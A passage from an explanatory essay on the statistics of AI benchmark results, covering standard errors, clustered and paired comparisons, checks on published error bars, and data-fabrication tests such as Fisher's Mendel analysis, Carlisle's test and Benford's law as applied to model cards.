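The two versions may still differ in ability. If their true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts each would produce a significant difference only about 12% of the time. AISI would need nearly 50 attempts per version for an 80% chance of finding one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also suggests a difference, describing the earlier version as very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the April version as much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. On the wider pattern, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that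 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded AISI's earlier trends, but calls it unclear whether a faster trend has begun.

The number of completed steps is more informative than the count of full successes. In the earlier test, the model averaged 22 of 32 steps. The three full successes account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the seven failures averaged between 17 and 18.5. Since each failure must have between 0 and 31 steps, a reader can work out, without seeing any individual attempt, that the standard error of the 22-step average must be between about 2 and 5 steps.

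All ten attempts were on the same simulated network. In Miller's terms, they are ten answers to one question, so even a correctly computed interval would describe the model's chance of success only on that network.

### Clustered items and repeated runs

In the formula, n must count independent items, and many benchmarks have fewer of those than they have questions. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will tend to get several questions wrong together. Miller therefore recommends a clustered standard error. Its square is

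simple variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where s̄ is the average score and the sum covers all pairs of different questions within the same cluster, counted in both orders. If scores in a cluster rise and fall together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as a single item.

Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks:

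| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (maths problems, each in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

DROP is about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent questions, a ninth of the number it contains. A programming benchmark could lose precision in the same way if its tasks come from the same code repository. The title of *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) is good advice for anyone planning a benchmark.

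An outsider can't calculate a clustered standard error without the result for each item. But if the clusters are of similar size, replacing n with the number of clusters gives the worst-case standard error. With few clusters, even Miller's correction gives error bars that are too narrow. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

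Repeated answers to the same question aren't independent. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each question, then calculating the standard error across questions. In an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two runs reduce the variance by a third compared with one run, and four runs halve it. More runs can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because repetition doesn't remove the variance that comes from which questions are on the test.

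Outsiders can use this to estimate a range for the standard error. GPT-5's 94.6% on AIME 2025 requires at least eight runs. If OpenAI used exactly eight, the standard error is between 1.5 and 4.1 points. The lower figure applies if all 30 questions were equally hard for the model, and the upper figure applies if it got the same questions right in every run. More runs would reduce the lower figure but not the upper one.

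### Two models on the same items

An analyst can find the standard error of the gap between two independent scores by squaring each score's standard error, adding the squares and taking the square root. GPT-5 solved 265 of the 730 SWE-bench Pro tasks, which puts it 7.4 percentage points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. The standard error of that gap is 2.6 points and its 95% interval runs from 2.4 to 12.4 points, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead is unlikely to be luck.

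But these scores are not really independent, since both models attempted the same tasks and probably found many of the same ones hard. Miller recommends subtracting the scores item by item, so that shared difficulty cancels out. For right-or-wrong items, the paired standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where b is the number of items that only the first model got right and c is the number that only the second got right. Items on which they agree add no noise.

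The same method works for one model under two conditions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study of how the software around a model affects its safety scores, Gringras (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the same 200 questions in two set-ups. The model answered safely 146 times in one and 158 times in the other. From those totals, an outsider would calculate a gap of 6 percentage points with an interval from −2.4 to 14.4. Gringras had the individual answers, and pairing them by question gives an interval from 0.5 to 11.5.

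An outsider can't compute that second interval from the totals alone. The totals are compatible with anything from 12 to 96 changed answers, so the paired standard error could be as low as 1.7 points or as high as 4.9. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limitation for image classifiers, where two models' accuracies set bounds on how much their errors can overlap but don't determine the overlap.

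A p-value is enough to recover the number of changed answers. Gringras also applied an exact paired test, and the largest p-value among the four models that improved, 0.058, must belong to GPT-5.2. Combined with the net gain of 12 safe answers, that p-value implies that 34 answers changed, 23 from unsafe to safe and 11 from safe to unsafe. The improvement is borderline, since the interval just excludes zero but the exact test just misses significance.

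Different models' scores on the same questions are usually somewhat positively correlated, so the unpaired interval is usually too wide. A claimed lead that is significant without pairing will normally be significant with pairing, provided the analyst has accounted for clusters, but a lead that fails the unpaired test may still be real. The error is more harmful in a safety table, where it makes it easier for a developer to report no significant increase in danger from one model to the next.

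Developers could solve this without releasing every answer. Miller asks them to publish the gap, its paired standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. Readers can calculate the paired standard error from the correlation and each model's own standard error.

### Checking a published error bar

When a developer publishes an error bar for a score on right-or-wrong items, readers can check it, because any two of the score, the item count and the error bar determine the third, apart from rounding. DEBIT (descriptive binary test) checks standard deviations in scientific papers this way and would need to be adapted to check the error bars in model cards.

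The analyst calculates √(p(1 − p)/n) and compares it with the published standard error. This check, DEBIT, is fairly coarse. A score of 72.0% with a standard error of 2.0 points fits any number of items from about 480 to 530, so GRIM is usually better at detecting a wrong denominator. But DEBIT still works for benchmarks with thousands of items, where GRIM has no power.

Miller's paper has a table of invented scores for two fictional models that is good for practicing this check. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the models score 83.6% and 86.7%, with standard errors of 3.2 and 3.0 points. For 164 problems, the formula gives 2.9 and 2.7. Both reported standard errors would fit a sample of 130 to 132 problems. In a real card, a reader would want to know whether about 30 problems were missing from the evaluation.

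A mismatch in a real card could easily have an innocent cause:

| Published error bar | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|
| About twice the formula's value | It is a 95% margin, or 1.96 standard errors |
| Larger by some other factor, up to three on DROP | The developer allowed for clusters |
| Smaller | The developer averaged several runs or gave partial credit |
| Smaller | The error bar covers only variation between runs, not the choice of questions |
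| Longer on one side of the score | It is a Wilson, exact or Bayesian interval |
| Larger or smaller | The score is an average over subsets of different sizes |

Baygin and colleagues show a version of the last problem. In their scenarios, scores averaged over several parts of a data set looked inconsistent only when the software tested them as if they came from a single pooled set.

DEBIT can also miss a mistake when scores allow partial credit. Among scores between 0 and 1 with a given average, the spread is greatest when every score is exactly 0 or 1. Error bars for partial-credit scores should therefore be smaller than the right-or-wrong formula gives. Miller found that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used that formula even for F1 scores, which can be fractions. Those error bars would pass DEBIT because they match the formula, even though it is the wrong one for F1 scores. Miller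 also thinks the report's intervals for reading tests are probably too narrow, because they ignore clusters.

Gringras's 2026 paper reports intervals that can be checked this way. One part compares multiple-choice and open-ended versions of ten factual questions about AI. Five models answered each question in two set-ups, giving 100 answers per format. Of these, 77 were correct in one format and 76 in the other. Treating the answers as independent gives an interval from −13 to +11 points for the difference. The published interval is −16 to +15.

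The published interval is wider because Gringras resampled whole questions instead of single answers to allow for clusters. In the main study, resampling whole questions narrows the interval instead. One set-up lowered the pooled safety score by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%. With about 15,000 answers on each side, the unpaired formula gives an interval from 6.3 to 8.3, slightly wider than the published 6.4 to 8.1. Each question appeared in both set-ups, so pairing made the comparison more precise. Neither mismatch is suspicious, but an analyst who knew only the percentages and totals would have had to ask about them. A narrow interval with no such explanation would deserve more attention, as would runs that agree more closely than expected by chance.

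### Leads on public leaderboards

Rankings often combine scores from many tasks, and a model can lead on average without leading on most of them. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public leaderboards for language, vision, speech and other kinds of models. On eight of them Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models, and on the other two every pair among 14. The higher-ranked model of each pair faced three checks:

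- **Size:** its average lead had to exceed 0.2 standard deviations of the task-by-task gaps.
- **Consistency:** it had to win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- **Stability:** the ranking had to survive the removal of any fifth of the tasks.

The share of pairs that failed at least one check ranged from 39% on a version of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, to 75% on a time-series forecasting benchmark. Across the ten leaderboards, 811 of 1,702 pairs (about 48%) passed all three checks. These pairs come from anywhere among the top models, so 48% is not the pass rate for first-place leads. On the MMLU leaderboard, though, failures were most common within the top ten, and the top two models' scores differed by only 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

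A model that fails a check can still have a real average lead if it is much better at a few tasks and slightly worse at the rest. Oh accepts this but objects to the description "state of the art", which readers may take to mean that the model is broadly better. The thresholds are conventions, although Oh chose lenient ones. The checks appeal to outsiders mainly because they need only a score for each task, which many leaderboards already publish.

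### Uncertainty from the set-up

Sampling error shrinks as a test gets longer, but errors caused by the set-up do not. Gringras's main study separates the two unusually well, because the same models answered largely the same questions in different scaffolds (software that organises a model's work, for example by splitting a task among several copies of the model). Gringras tested six models from February 2026 on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and appropriate refusal. The models answered through a plain request and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers in total.

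Two of the scaffolds hardly mattered on average, with a fall of 0.8 points each. The third, map-reduce, caused the fall of 7.3 points. It breaks a question into parts, gives each part to a separate copy of the model and combines the answers. Its effect varied widely between models:

| Model | Safe answers with a plain request | Change with map-reduce (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 |
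| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +0.9 |

Opus 4.6 answered roughly 2,600 questions in each set-up, which gives its 85.2% score an error bar of about ±1.4 points. Changing the scaffold moved the score by eleven times that margin. On the truthfulness benchmark alone, map-reduce lowered some models' scores by up to 38 points.

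Much of the fall seems to come from how map-reduce presents the questions. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the copies that worked on the parts usually didn't see the answer options. When Gringras put the options back on a set of 200 questions, four of the five models recovered 40% to 91% of their losses, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. (The GPT-5.2 example above, with 146 and 158 safe answers, comes from this experiment.) The lower scores are real for anyone who runs these tests through map-reduce, but they are weak evidence that the models themselves became less safe.

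Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build much of the test software and also included it among the models tested. Without that model, the pooled fall is still 5.6 points. The study's scaffolds are simple versions of common designs, so commercial products may behave differently.

When two scores in a model card come from different harnesses, an interval calculated from sample sizes is a minimum, because it leaves out any effect of the difference in set-up. The set-up may even affect how the models rank. In Gringras's separate comparison of question formats, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best on multiple-choice questions, scoring 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus 4.6. On open-ended versions of the same questions, graded by a model instead of an answer key, Opus 4.6 came first with 75.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%.

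## Results that vary less than chance allows

A standard error also predicts how much honestly reported results should vary. If the results vary much less than that, someone may have selected, adjusted or invented them.

Invented data tend to vary too little. In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, Fisher (1936) explained that most people underestimate how often large deviations occur by chance, so fictitious data usually fit expectations too well. For example, four coin tosses come up all heads or all tails 12.5% of the time, but people asked to imagine four tosses almost never produce such a run.

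### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel crossed pea plants in the 1850s and 1860s and found simple ratios among their descendants. In one experiment his theory predicted three round seeds for every wrinkled one. He counted 5,474 round seeds out of 7,324, 19 fewer than predicted. The standard error of that count is 37, so a gap that size is unremarkable. But all seven of his 3:1 experiments landed within one standard error of the prediction, which would happen by chance only about 7% of the time.

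Fisher extended the comparison to all of Mendel's experiments with a chi-squared statistic. For each category, he squared the gap between the observed and expected counts, divided by the expected count and added up the results. If the theory is right, the total should be close to the number of independent comparisons, known as the degrees of freedom. Mendel's data had 84 degrees of freedom and a total of only 41.6. Fisher put the chance of agreement this close at 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments a million times and got 2 in 100,000.

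Some of Mendel's counts seemed to agree with a wrong prediction. To find out whether a plant carried a hidden trait, Mendel grew ten of its offspring and checked them for it. A carrier has a 5.6% chance (0.75 to the tenth power) of producing ten offspring without the trait, so he should have misclassified some carriers as pure. By Fisher's calculation, about 222 of 600 plants should have looked pure, but Mendel reported 201, close to the 200 he expected.

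Fisher concluded that most of the data "have been falsified so as to agree closely with Mendel's expectations", possibly by an assistant. He also considered whether Mendel had innocently given his theory the benefit of the doubt when sorting deformed or discoloured seeds, but thought this couldn't explain the results for whole plants. Pires and Branco accept his statistics but dispute the fraud, arguing that an unconscious bias in how Mendel experimented is enough to produce the pattern. *Mendel*, a 2022 review, describes leading pea geneticists as still on opposite sides, although it reports that one of them has ruled out an unusual feature of pea reproduction as the explanation.

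### Standard deviations that were too alike

In 2011 the psychologist Lawrence Sanna and colleagues reported that people behave more kindly when they are physically higher up. In one experiment, participants on a stage, in an orchestra pit or at ground level poured hot sauce for a stranger to eat. The three groups' averages ranged from about 40 to 86 grams, but their standard deviations were almost equal, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65.

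Simonsohn (2012), in *Just post it*, asked how often honest samples would have standard deviations this similar. With 15 people per group, each standard deviation has a standard error of about 4.6 grams. Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, assuming that the true standard deviations were identical, which makes close agreement more likely. Even so, only 1.3% of the simulations showed agreement this close. For all three experiments in the paper together, the figure was 15 in 100,000.

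In the second case, Dirk Smeesters had reported quiz scores for 12 groups, six predicted to do well and six badly. The averages within each set of six were too similar. The probability of chance producing averages that similar was 21 in 100,000.

Simonsohn did not rely on these probabilities alone, partly because he had calculated them after noticing the pattern. He found the same anomaly in other papers by both researchers but not in similar studies by other people. He then obtained the raw data, which ruled out reporting errors and revealed further problems. In another Smeesters study, participants had said how much they would pay for each of two nearly identical T-shirts. The two valuations had a correlation of −0.67, whereas Simonsohn got +0.80 when he ran the same task himself. Both researchers resigned after their universities investigated. Simonsohn also mentions a third case that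 he considered almost certainly fraudulent but could not settle without access to the raw data.

Simonsohn (2014) argues in *Fake Data* that the same lack of noise is more damning for the psychologists than for Mendel because they had different things to gain. Mendel's theory predicted exact ratios, so discarding a few plants or repeating a disappointing experiment would have made his results look better and also less noisy. Smeesters only needed the high groups to differ from the low ones. He gained nothing from making the six low averages match, and dropping inconvenient participants would, if anything, have made those averages differ more. Ordinary p-hacking could therefore explain Mendel's data but not Smeesters's.

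### Clinical trials with matching groups

When investigators allocate patients to groups at random, the groups' average ages, weights and blood pressures should differ a little by chance. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist, developed a test of whether they differ by about as much as chance would produce. It calculates a p-value for each of these baseline variables, then combines them into one for the whole trial. The test helped expose the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii, for whom Retraction Watch (2017) counted 183 retractions.

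Carlisle (2017), in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling*, applied the test to 5,087 trials in eight journals. By chance, 10% of trials should have had groups that were extremely alike or extremely different. The share was 15.2% among unretracted trials and 43% among the 72 retracted ones. A much stricter cut-off of 1 in 10,000 flagged 82 unretracted trials but only 8 of the 72 retracted ones, so passing the test is weak evidence that a trial is sound.

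Critics, including Piraino (2017) in *Issues in the statistical detection of data fabrication and data errors*, pointed out innocent causes such as rounding, skewed data and allocation methods that deliberately balance the groups. Authors also confuse standard deviations with standard errors, which can make groups look far too similar or far too different. Baseline variables are often correlated as well. Taller patients tend to be heavier, so two groups that happen to match in height will probably match in weight too, and the test counts one coincidence twice.

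Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*, measured some of these effects in 568 trials across many fields of medicine. Groups were suspiciously alike in 7.9% of the trials, against 5% expected. Rounding and deliberate balancing made no significant difference, but correlation had a large effect. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between the variables in each trial lowered the share to 6.0%, and assuming 0.4 lowered it to 3.3%, below the expected level. Klang and Olsson still recommend the test for screening. They have stronger evidence for an excess of trials whose groups differ too much, because that excess shrank but persisted even at a correlation of 0.8.

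Retraction Watch quotes two editorialists who thought cheats could quite easily invent data that pass the check. The editor of *Anaesthesia* replied that his journal still catches plagiarists every week, even though plagiarism software is freely available too.

### The Test of Insufficient Variance

The same idea works on a set of p-values. Schimmack (2014), in *The Test of Insufficient Variance (TIVA)*, proposes three steps:

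1. Convert each p-value to a z-score, the number of standard errors between the result and zero effect. A two-sided p of 0.05 becomes 1.96.
2. Calculate the variance of the k z-scores. Chance alone gives each z-score a variance of 1, and real differences between the studies can only add to it, so the true variance should be at least 1.
3. Multiply the variance by k − 1 and compare the result with the lower end of a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

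If each study has a 50% chance of reaching significance and researchers publish only the successes, the variance of the published z-scores drops from 1 to 0.36. Schimmack's main example is a 2011 article by Daryl Bem that claimed evidence of precognition in ten studies. The z-scores from those studies have a variance of 0.19, and chance would produce a value that low about once in 200 times.

His other example, nine experiments on how reminders of money affect behaviour, contains mistakes. He gives the z-score for a p-value of 0.021 as 2.99, but it should be 2.31. His variance of 0.054 is about right for the correct z-score, but multiplying it by 8 gives 0.43, not the 1.12 he reports. The probability should then be below 1 in 10,000, not 1 in 381, so the mistakes make his case look weaker than it is.

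The test needs independent p-values, and it loses power when the studies differ a lot in sample size or true effect, because those differences add variance that can hide a suspiciously small spread in the results. In a comment on the post, the statistician Jerry Brunner says the test is also less likely to flag a problem when most of the studies had high power. The main obstacle for AI reports is that model cards contain few p-values, and scores from the same model on overlapping benchmarks would not be independent. A developer would have to publish a series of separate experiments, such as human trials of how much a model helps novices, before TIVA could be applied.

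### Repeated runs of a benchmark

Simonsohn's cases come from psychology and Carlisle's from medicine. AI papers usually present close agreement between runs as a sign of reliability. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives standard deviations over three runs of each benchmark and notes that almost 90% of the results vary by less than one point. Could an outsider use such figures to look for invented runs?

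The obvious method is to compare the scatter between runs with the binomial formula √(p(1 − p)/n) from the last section. This method doesn't work, because each run uses the same items. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items. A model always solves 250 of them, never solves 125, and solves each of the other 125 half the time. Its average score is 62.5%, for which the formula predicts a standard deviation of 2.2 points between runs. But the 375 items with a fixed outcome add no scatter at all. The correct formula is

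√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

where pᵢ is the model's chance of solving item i. Only the 125 uncertain items contribute, and the true standard deviation is 1.1 points.

An analyst who used the binomial formula in a chi-squared test like Schimmack's with a 5% cut-off would flag this honest developer about 17% of the time after three runs, 38% after five and 81% after ten. More runs make a false alarm more likely because they give a more precise estimate of the low scatter.

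Real models behave much like the one in the example. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both kinds of variation on a programming benchmark. Binomial intervals that counted every attempt as independent were about twice as wide as they should have been for the model's score on that fixed set of problems, and about half as wide as they should have been for its likely score on new problems. Repeating the benchmark could therefore reduce the variance of a typical model's score by a factor of at most 1.34, compared with 1.36 in the 500-item example.

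*cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of how fast AI agents operate a computer, has an even more lopsided set of tasks. GPT-6 Astra attempted all 50 five times. It fully solved 42 in every run, two in four of the five runs, and six in none. The binomial formula predicts a standard deviation of 4.7 points for its success rate of 87.2%. The reported average score, which includes partial credit, is 90.82%, with a standard deviation of 1.79 points. These figures imply that the two tasks solved four times both failed in the same run and that the other four runs had identical scores. A binomial test on the success rates would give a p-value of 0.034 and wrongly suggest a problem with the results.

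*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle-physics software, found the same pattern in ten set-ups. Over five runs of 28 tasks, the number of passes had an average standard deviation of 0.94. The binomial formula gives at least 2.1 for any pass rate between 20% and 80%.

Greedy decoding can reduce the scatter further. The model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of one), so in principle it gives the same answer every time. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran one vision model with greedy decoding and three random seeds, and the standard deviation was below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. The paper warns against treating this spread as a confidence interval, because all three runs used the same items.

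If a card gives only the average score, no amount of agreement between runs is suspicious, because the model may solve the same items every time. The developer could make a valid test possible by publishing the pass rate for each item, which gives the correct expected scatter, or by drawing a fresh random sample of items for each run, so that the binomial formula applies. Either way, the analyst needs more runs than most developers report. If the published scatter were half of what it should be, a test with the usual 5% cut-off would detect this about 85% of the time with ten runs, but only 19% of the time with three.

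The binomial formula is more useful as an upper limit. When answers within a run are independent, the true standard deviation between runs cannot exceed it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on small mathematics benchmarks and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the highest on a test of 30 questions. The limit for 30 questions is 9.1 points. The 15-point figure may be the gap between the best and worst runs, or something may have made answers in the same run tend to be right or wrong together.

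### Matching error bars

Simonsohn's test of standard deviations also needs care, because similar scores on the same number of right-or-wrong items must have similar standard errors. With 500 items, scores of 60%, 65% and 70% have standard errors of 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0 points, and this similarity is not evidence of misconduct.

Scores on a wider scale, such as experts' grades or the time participants take, don't have this problem. If a card reports standard deviations for several groups of people, an analyst could repeat Simonsohn's simulation almost unchanged.

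Standard deviations between runs may be the most promising target. This would be a new use of the test, but the calculation is simple. A standard deviation computed from only three runs is often less than half or more than one and a half times its true value. Suppose a table gives "±0.5" for five benchmarks in a row. Even if the true value were exactly 0.5 for all five, each three-run estimate would round to 0.5 only about 15% of the time, and all five would do so in fewer than one in 10,000 tables. If the true values differed, five matching entries would be even less likely. The fixed-items objection doesn't apply, because the analyst compares the standard deviations with one another instead of with the binomial formula.

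Jais 3's standard deviations appear to vary enough to pass this check. They average 0.2 points or less on several large benchmarks and 3.1 on a test of long documents, where one reaches 4.2. Before suspecting fabrication in a more uniform table, an analyst should ask whether the developer calculated one typical error bar and printed it in every row.

### Scores that rise too smoothly

A developer might also report scores that climb very evenly from one model version to the next. As with Mendel's ratios, there is a possible motive if the company has promised steady progress. But it is hard to say how much honestly reported scores should scatter around the trend. Developers usually test all the versions on the same items, so an unusually easy or hard selection shifts all their scores together and adds little scatter.

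Training also adds random variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning, changing only the random seed, and found that the resulting variation was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item benchmark. That project was small, and its figure may not apply to the largest models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes how to measure this variation by training the same model several times, but considers the method too expensive at large scale. Outsiders therefore have no reliable figure to compare a developer's series with.

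Developers also choose which versions to release. If a company releases only models that beat their predecessors, its published scores will rise with every release, even if nobody alters a number.

A product line rarely has enough versions for a sensitive test. Suppose four versions have scores with independent standard errors of two points each. The scores would be significantly too smooth at the 5% level only if they lay within about a third of a point of a straight line, on average. Even then, one in 20 honestly reported series with a straight underlying trend would look that smooth by chance.

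## Digit analysis

Analysts can also look for invented numbers by counting how often each digit appears. They use two tests, one for first digits and one for last digits.

Benford's law describes first digits. In many collections of numbers, the share that begin with the digit d is close to

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30.1% begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and only 4.6% with 9. Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011), in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, illustrate the pattern with an investment of $100 that doubles every year. Its value begins with 1 for 12 months, until it reaches $200. It then needs only seven months to reach $300, and later less than two months to get from $900 to $1,000. The whole climb from $100 to $1,000 takes 40 months, and 12 is 30% of 40.

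Benford's law applies to numbers that span several orders of magnitude, such as city populations or company sales. It doesn't apply to the heights of adults in centimetres, because nearly all of them begin with 1.

The terminal-digit test assumes that the digits 0 to 9 are equally common in the last place. This is reasonable if researchers record a measurement to more digits than they could reproduce. *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution*, a guide from the US Office of Research Integrity, gives the example of a radioactivity count that comes out as 5179, 5118 and 5134 on three attempts, where the 51 reflects the sample and the last two digits are noise.

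For either test, the analyst can use the chi-squared statistic that Fisher applied to Mendel's peas. Here, though, a total is suspicious when it is too large, which means the digits don't fit the expected pattern.

### How people invent digits

Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman (1995), in *Data fabrication*, asked people to make up three-digit lottery numbers with digits as random as possible, and many failed. Among their 8,280 digits, 1 was the most common, followed by 2, 3, 6, 4, 9, 7, 0, 8 and 5. People did best with the first of the three digits, but success in one position was not associated with success in another. Real fabricators would probably do worse, since they have to concentrate on making the first digits plausible and give the last ones little thought.

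First digits are less useful than later digits for detecting fabrication. In *Not the First Digit! Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraudulent Scientific Data*, Diekmann found that the first digits of faked data roughly followed Benford's law, with low digits more common than high ones, while the second, third and fourth digits fitted it less well.

The terminal-digit test has helped in misconduct investigations. In one ORI case, a researcher recorded radioactivity counts for samples that had never been cut out of the experimental sheets, so no machine could have counted them. The last digits of these counts differed significantly from uniform, while those of the genuine counts in the same notebook did not. In another case, ORI found the same difference between columns of a published table that lacked supporting notebook data and columns that had it. *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated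 Data* (2013) describes a laboratory where one investigator's cell counts failed the test at any reasonable level of significance, while the colleagues' counts passed.

In all three cases the analysts had comparable, undisputed numbers, which showed that honest last digits in that kind of work were uniform. In a controlled trial, however, digit analyses did no better than chance at telling genuine data from fabricated data. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019) compared 21 genuine data sets from a classic psychology experiment with 28 that participants had fabricated. On the same data, the performance of checks of variances, effect sizes and the relationships between variables ranged from fairly good to excellent.

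### Elections and economics papers

Some election analysts apply Benford's law to the second digit of vote counts, because first digits depend too heavily on the size of the voting districts. Under the law, second digits should average 4.187. Deckert and colleagues simulated fair elections, then took an average of 15% of the loser's votes and gave them to the winner. They counted how often a candidate's average second digit differed from 4.187 at the 1% significance level:

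| Simulated districts | Fair results flagged | Fraudulent results flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All the same size | 78% | 71% |
| Varying in size | 34% | 40% |

(The column totals in their table for the 40% figure are left over from an earlier table, but the row totals are right.)

The test also gave a more suspicious result for the cleaner of two elections in Ukraine. The Supreme Court annulled the November 2004 presidential runoff after evidence of massive fraud, and voters returned in December for a closely watched rerun. Across 755 counties, the second digits of the turnout figures averaged 4.22 in November, about 0.3 standard errors from the mean expected under Benford's law, and 4.39 in December, 1.9 standard errors from it.

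In *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*, Mebane (2011) objects that the simulations used normal distributions, whose second digits generally don't follow Benford's law, and that the Ukrainian test should have used precincts instead of counties. But Mebane agrees that a second-digit mean different from 4.187 is not in itself evidence of fraud. The mean for presidential votes in Los Angeles differed substantially from 4.187 in 2000 and 2004, and no reasonable person suspects massive fraud there. Last digits gave clearer evidence in Russia, where Mebane and a colleague found that too many precinct totals ended in 0 or 5. Officials who make up results to meet a target have an obvious reason to use round numbers, but nobody has a good theory of how election fraud affects second digits.

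Diekmann and Jann (2010), in *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection*, had already called it very doubtful that the law can separate manipulated statistical estimates from honest ones. Lazebnik and Gorlitsky (2023), in *Can We Mathematically Spot Possible Manipulation of Results in Research Manuscripts*, are more optimistic. Their method comes closest to what a reader of model cards would need, because it uses only published averages, standard deviations and regression coefficients. It correctly classified 79 of 100 data sets, half of which they had altered with random noise. They then applied it to 100 recent papers from leading economics journals and described the results as alarming.

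The results look much less alarming next to the number of false alarms we would expect if every paper were honest:

| Confidence level | Papers flagged | Expected false alarms in 100 honest papers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 10 |
| 92% | 8 | 8 |
| 94% | 6 | 6 |
| 96% | 3 | 4 |
| 98% | 2 | 2 |

The last column relies on the usual meaning of "confidence level", which may not apply because the method averages several scores for each paper. If that meaning applies, the survey found no sign of manipulation.

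### Benchmark scores

Nobody appears to have published a digit test of machine-learning results. Fazekas and Kovács's test of classifier scores has a similar purpose but doesn't analyze digits. The first question in applying digit tests to model cards is whether the tests' premises hold there.

Benford's law clearly does not fit benchmark scores, which lie between 0 and 100 and tend to bunch near the top. The law implies that only 30% of numbers begin with 5 or higher, so ten honest scores between 50% and 99% would have a probability of about 6 in a million under it. First digits also depend on the arbitrary choice between reporting success rates and error rates. A success rate of 89.6% begins with 8, but the equivalent error rate of 10.4% begins with 1.

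The terminal-digit test looks more promising at first. A score on 500 items typically has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the digit after the decimal point is mostly noise, as the test requires. But the number of items limits which last digits are possible:

| Items in a single run | Possible last digits of a one-decimal percentage |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0, 3, 7 |
| 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 0, 5 |
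| 500 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 1,000 | all ten |

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the score from a single run is a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, and its first decimal digit is always even. An analyst who expected all digits to be equally common would eventually call the whole Vals AI leaderboard for this benchmark suspicious.

An analyst can correct for this by working out the expected last digits for each denominator. But anyone who knows the denominator can use GRIM instead, which can show that a single score is impossible. The digit test needs hundreds of scores and at best shows that something is wrong with some of them.

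### How many numbers the test needs

The usual measure of how far digits depart from their expected shares is

w = √(Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the true share of digit i and qᵢ is the expected share, here 10%. If five of the digits each make up 12% of the total and the other five each make up 8%, w is 0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with the usual 5% cut-off, a chi-squared test needs about 390 independent numbers.

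Few model cards are likely to have that many suitable numbers. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has about forty pages of benchmark results, and it would need about ten usable scores per page. The analyst would have to leave out repeated scores, most figures for competitors' models, and scores whose denominators restrict the last digit. Pooling cards from several releases would give a larger sample, but a failed test wouldn't show which card had the problem.

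Cruder fabrications are easier to detect. If a fabricator never ended a number in 0 or 5 and used the other eight digits equally often, w would be 0.5 and about 63 numbers would be enough to detect it. But an honest table can depart just as far from uniformity. Suppose half of its scores come from single runs over 500 items and the rest have uniform last digits. Three-quarters of the scores would then end in an even digit, and w would again be 0.5. With 63 scores, the test would wrongly flag this table about 80% of the time.

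### Token counts, timings and raw logs

Digit tests suit quantities that can vary over a wide range, such as the number of tokens a model uses on each task, the time it takes or the cost. How well Benford's law fits depends on that range. Suppose the logarithms of a model's task times follow a normal distribution. If the middle 95% of times span a factor of 100, the share beginning with 1 will be within half a percentage point of the 30.1% predicted by Benford's law. If they span only a factor of 10, the share can be anywhere from about 16% to 44%, depending on the median time.

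Last digits are easier to use. The final digits of counts like 48,317 tokens should be close to uniformly distributed, as long as the analyst excludes runs that stopped at a fixed token or time limit. Costs need more care, because a fixed price per request can make some final digits more common.

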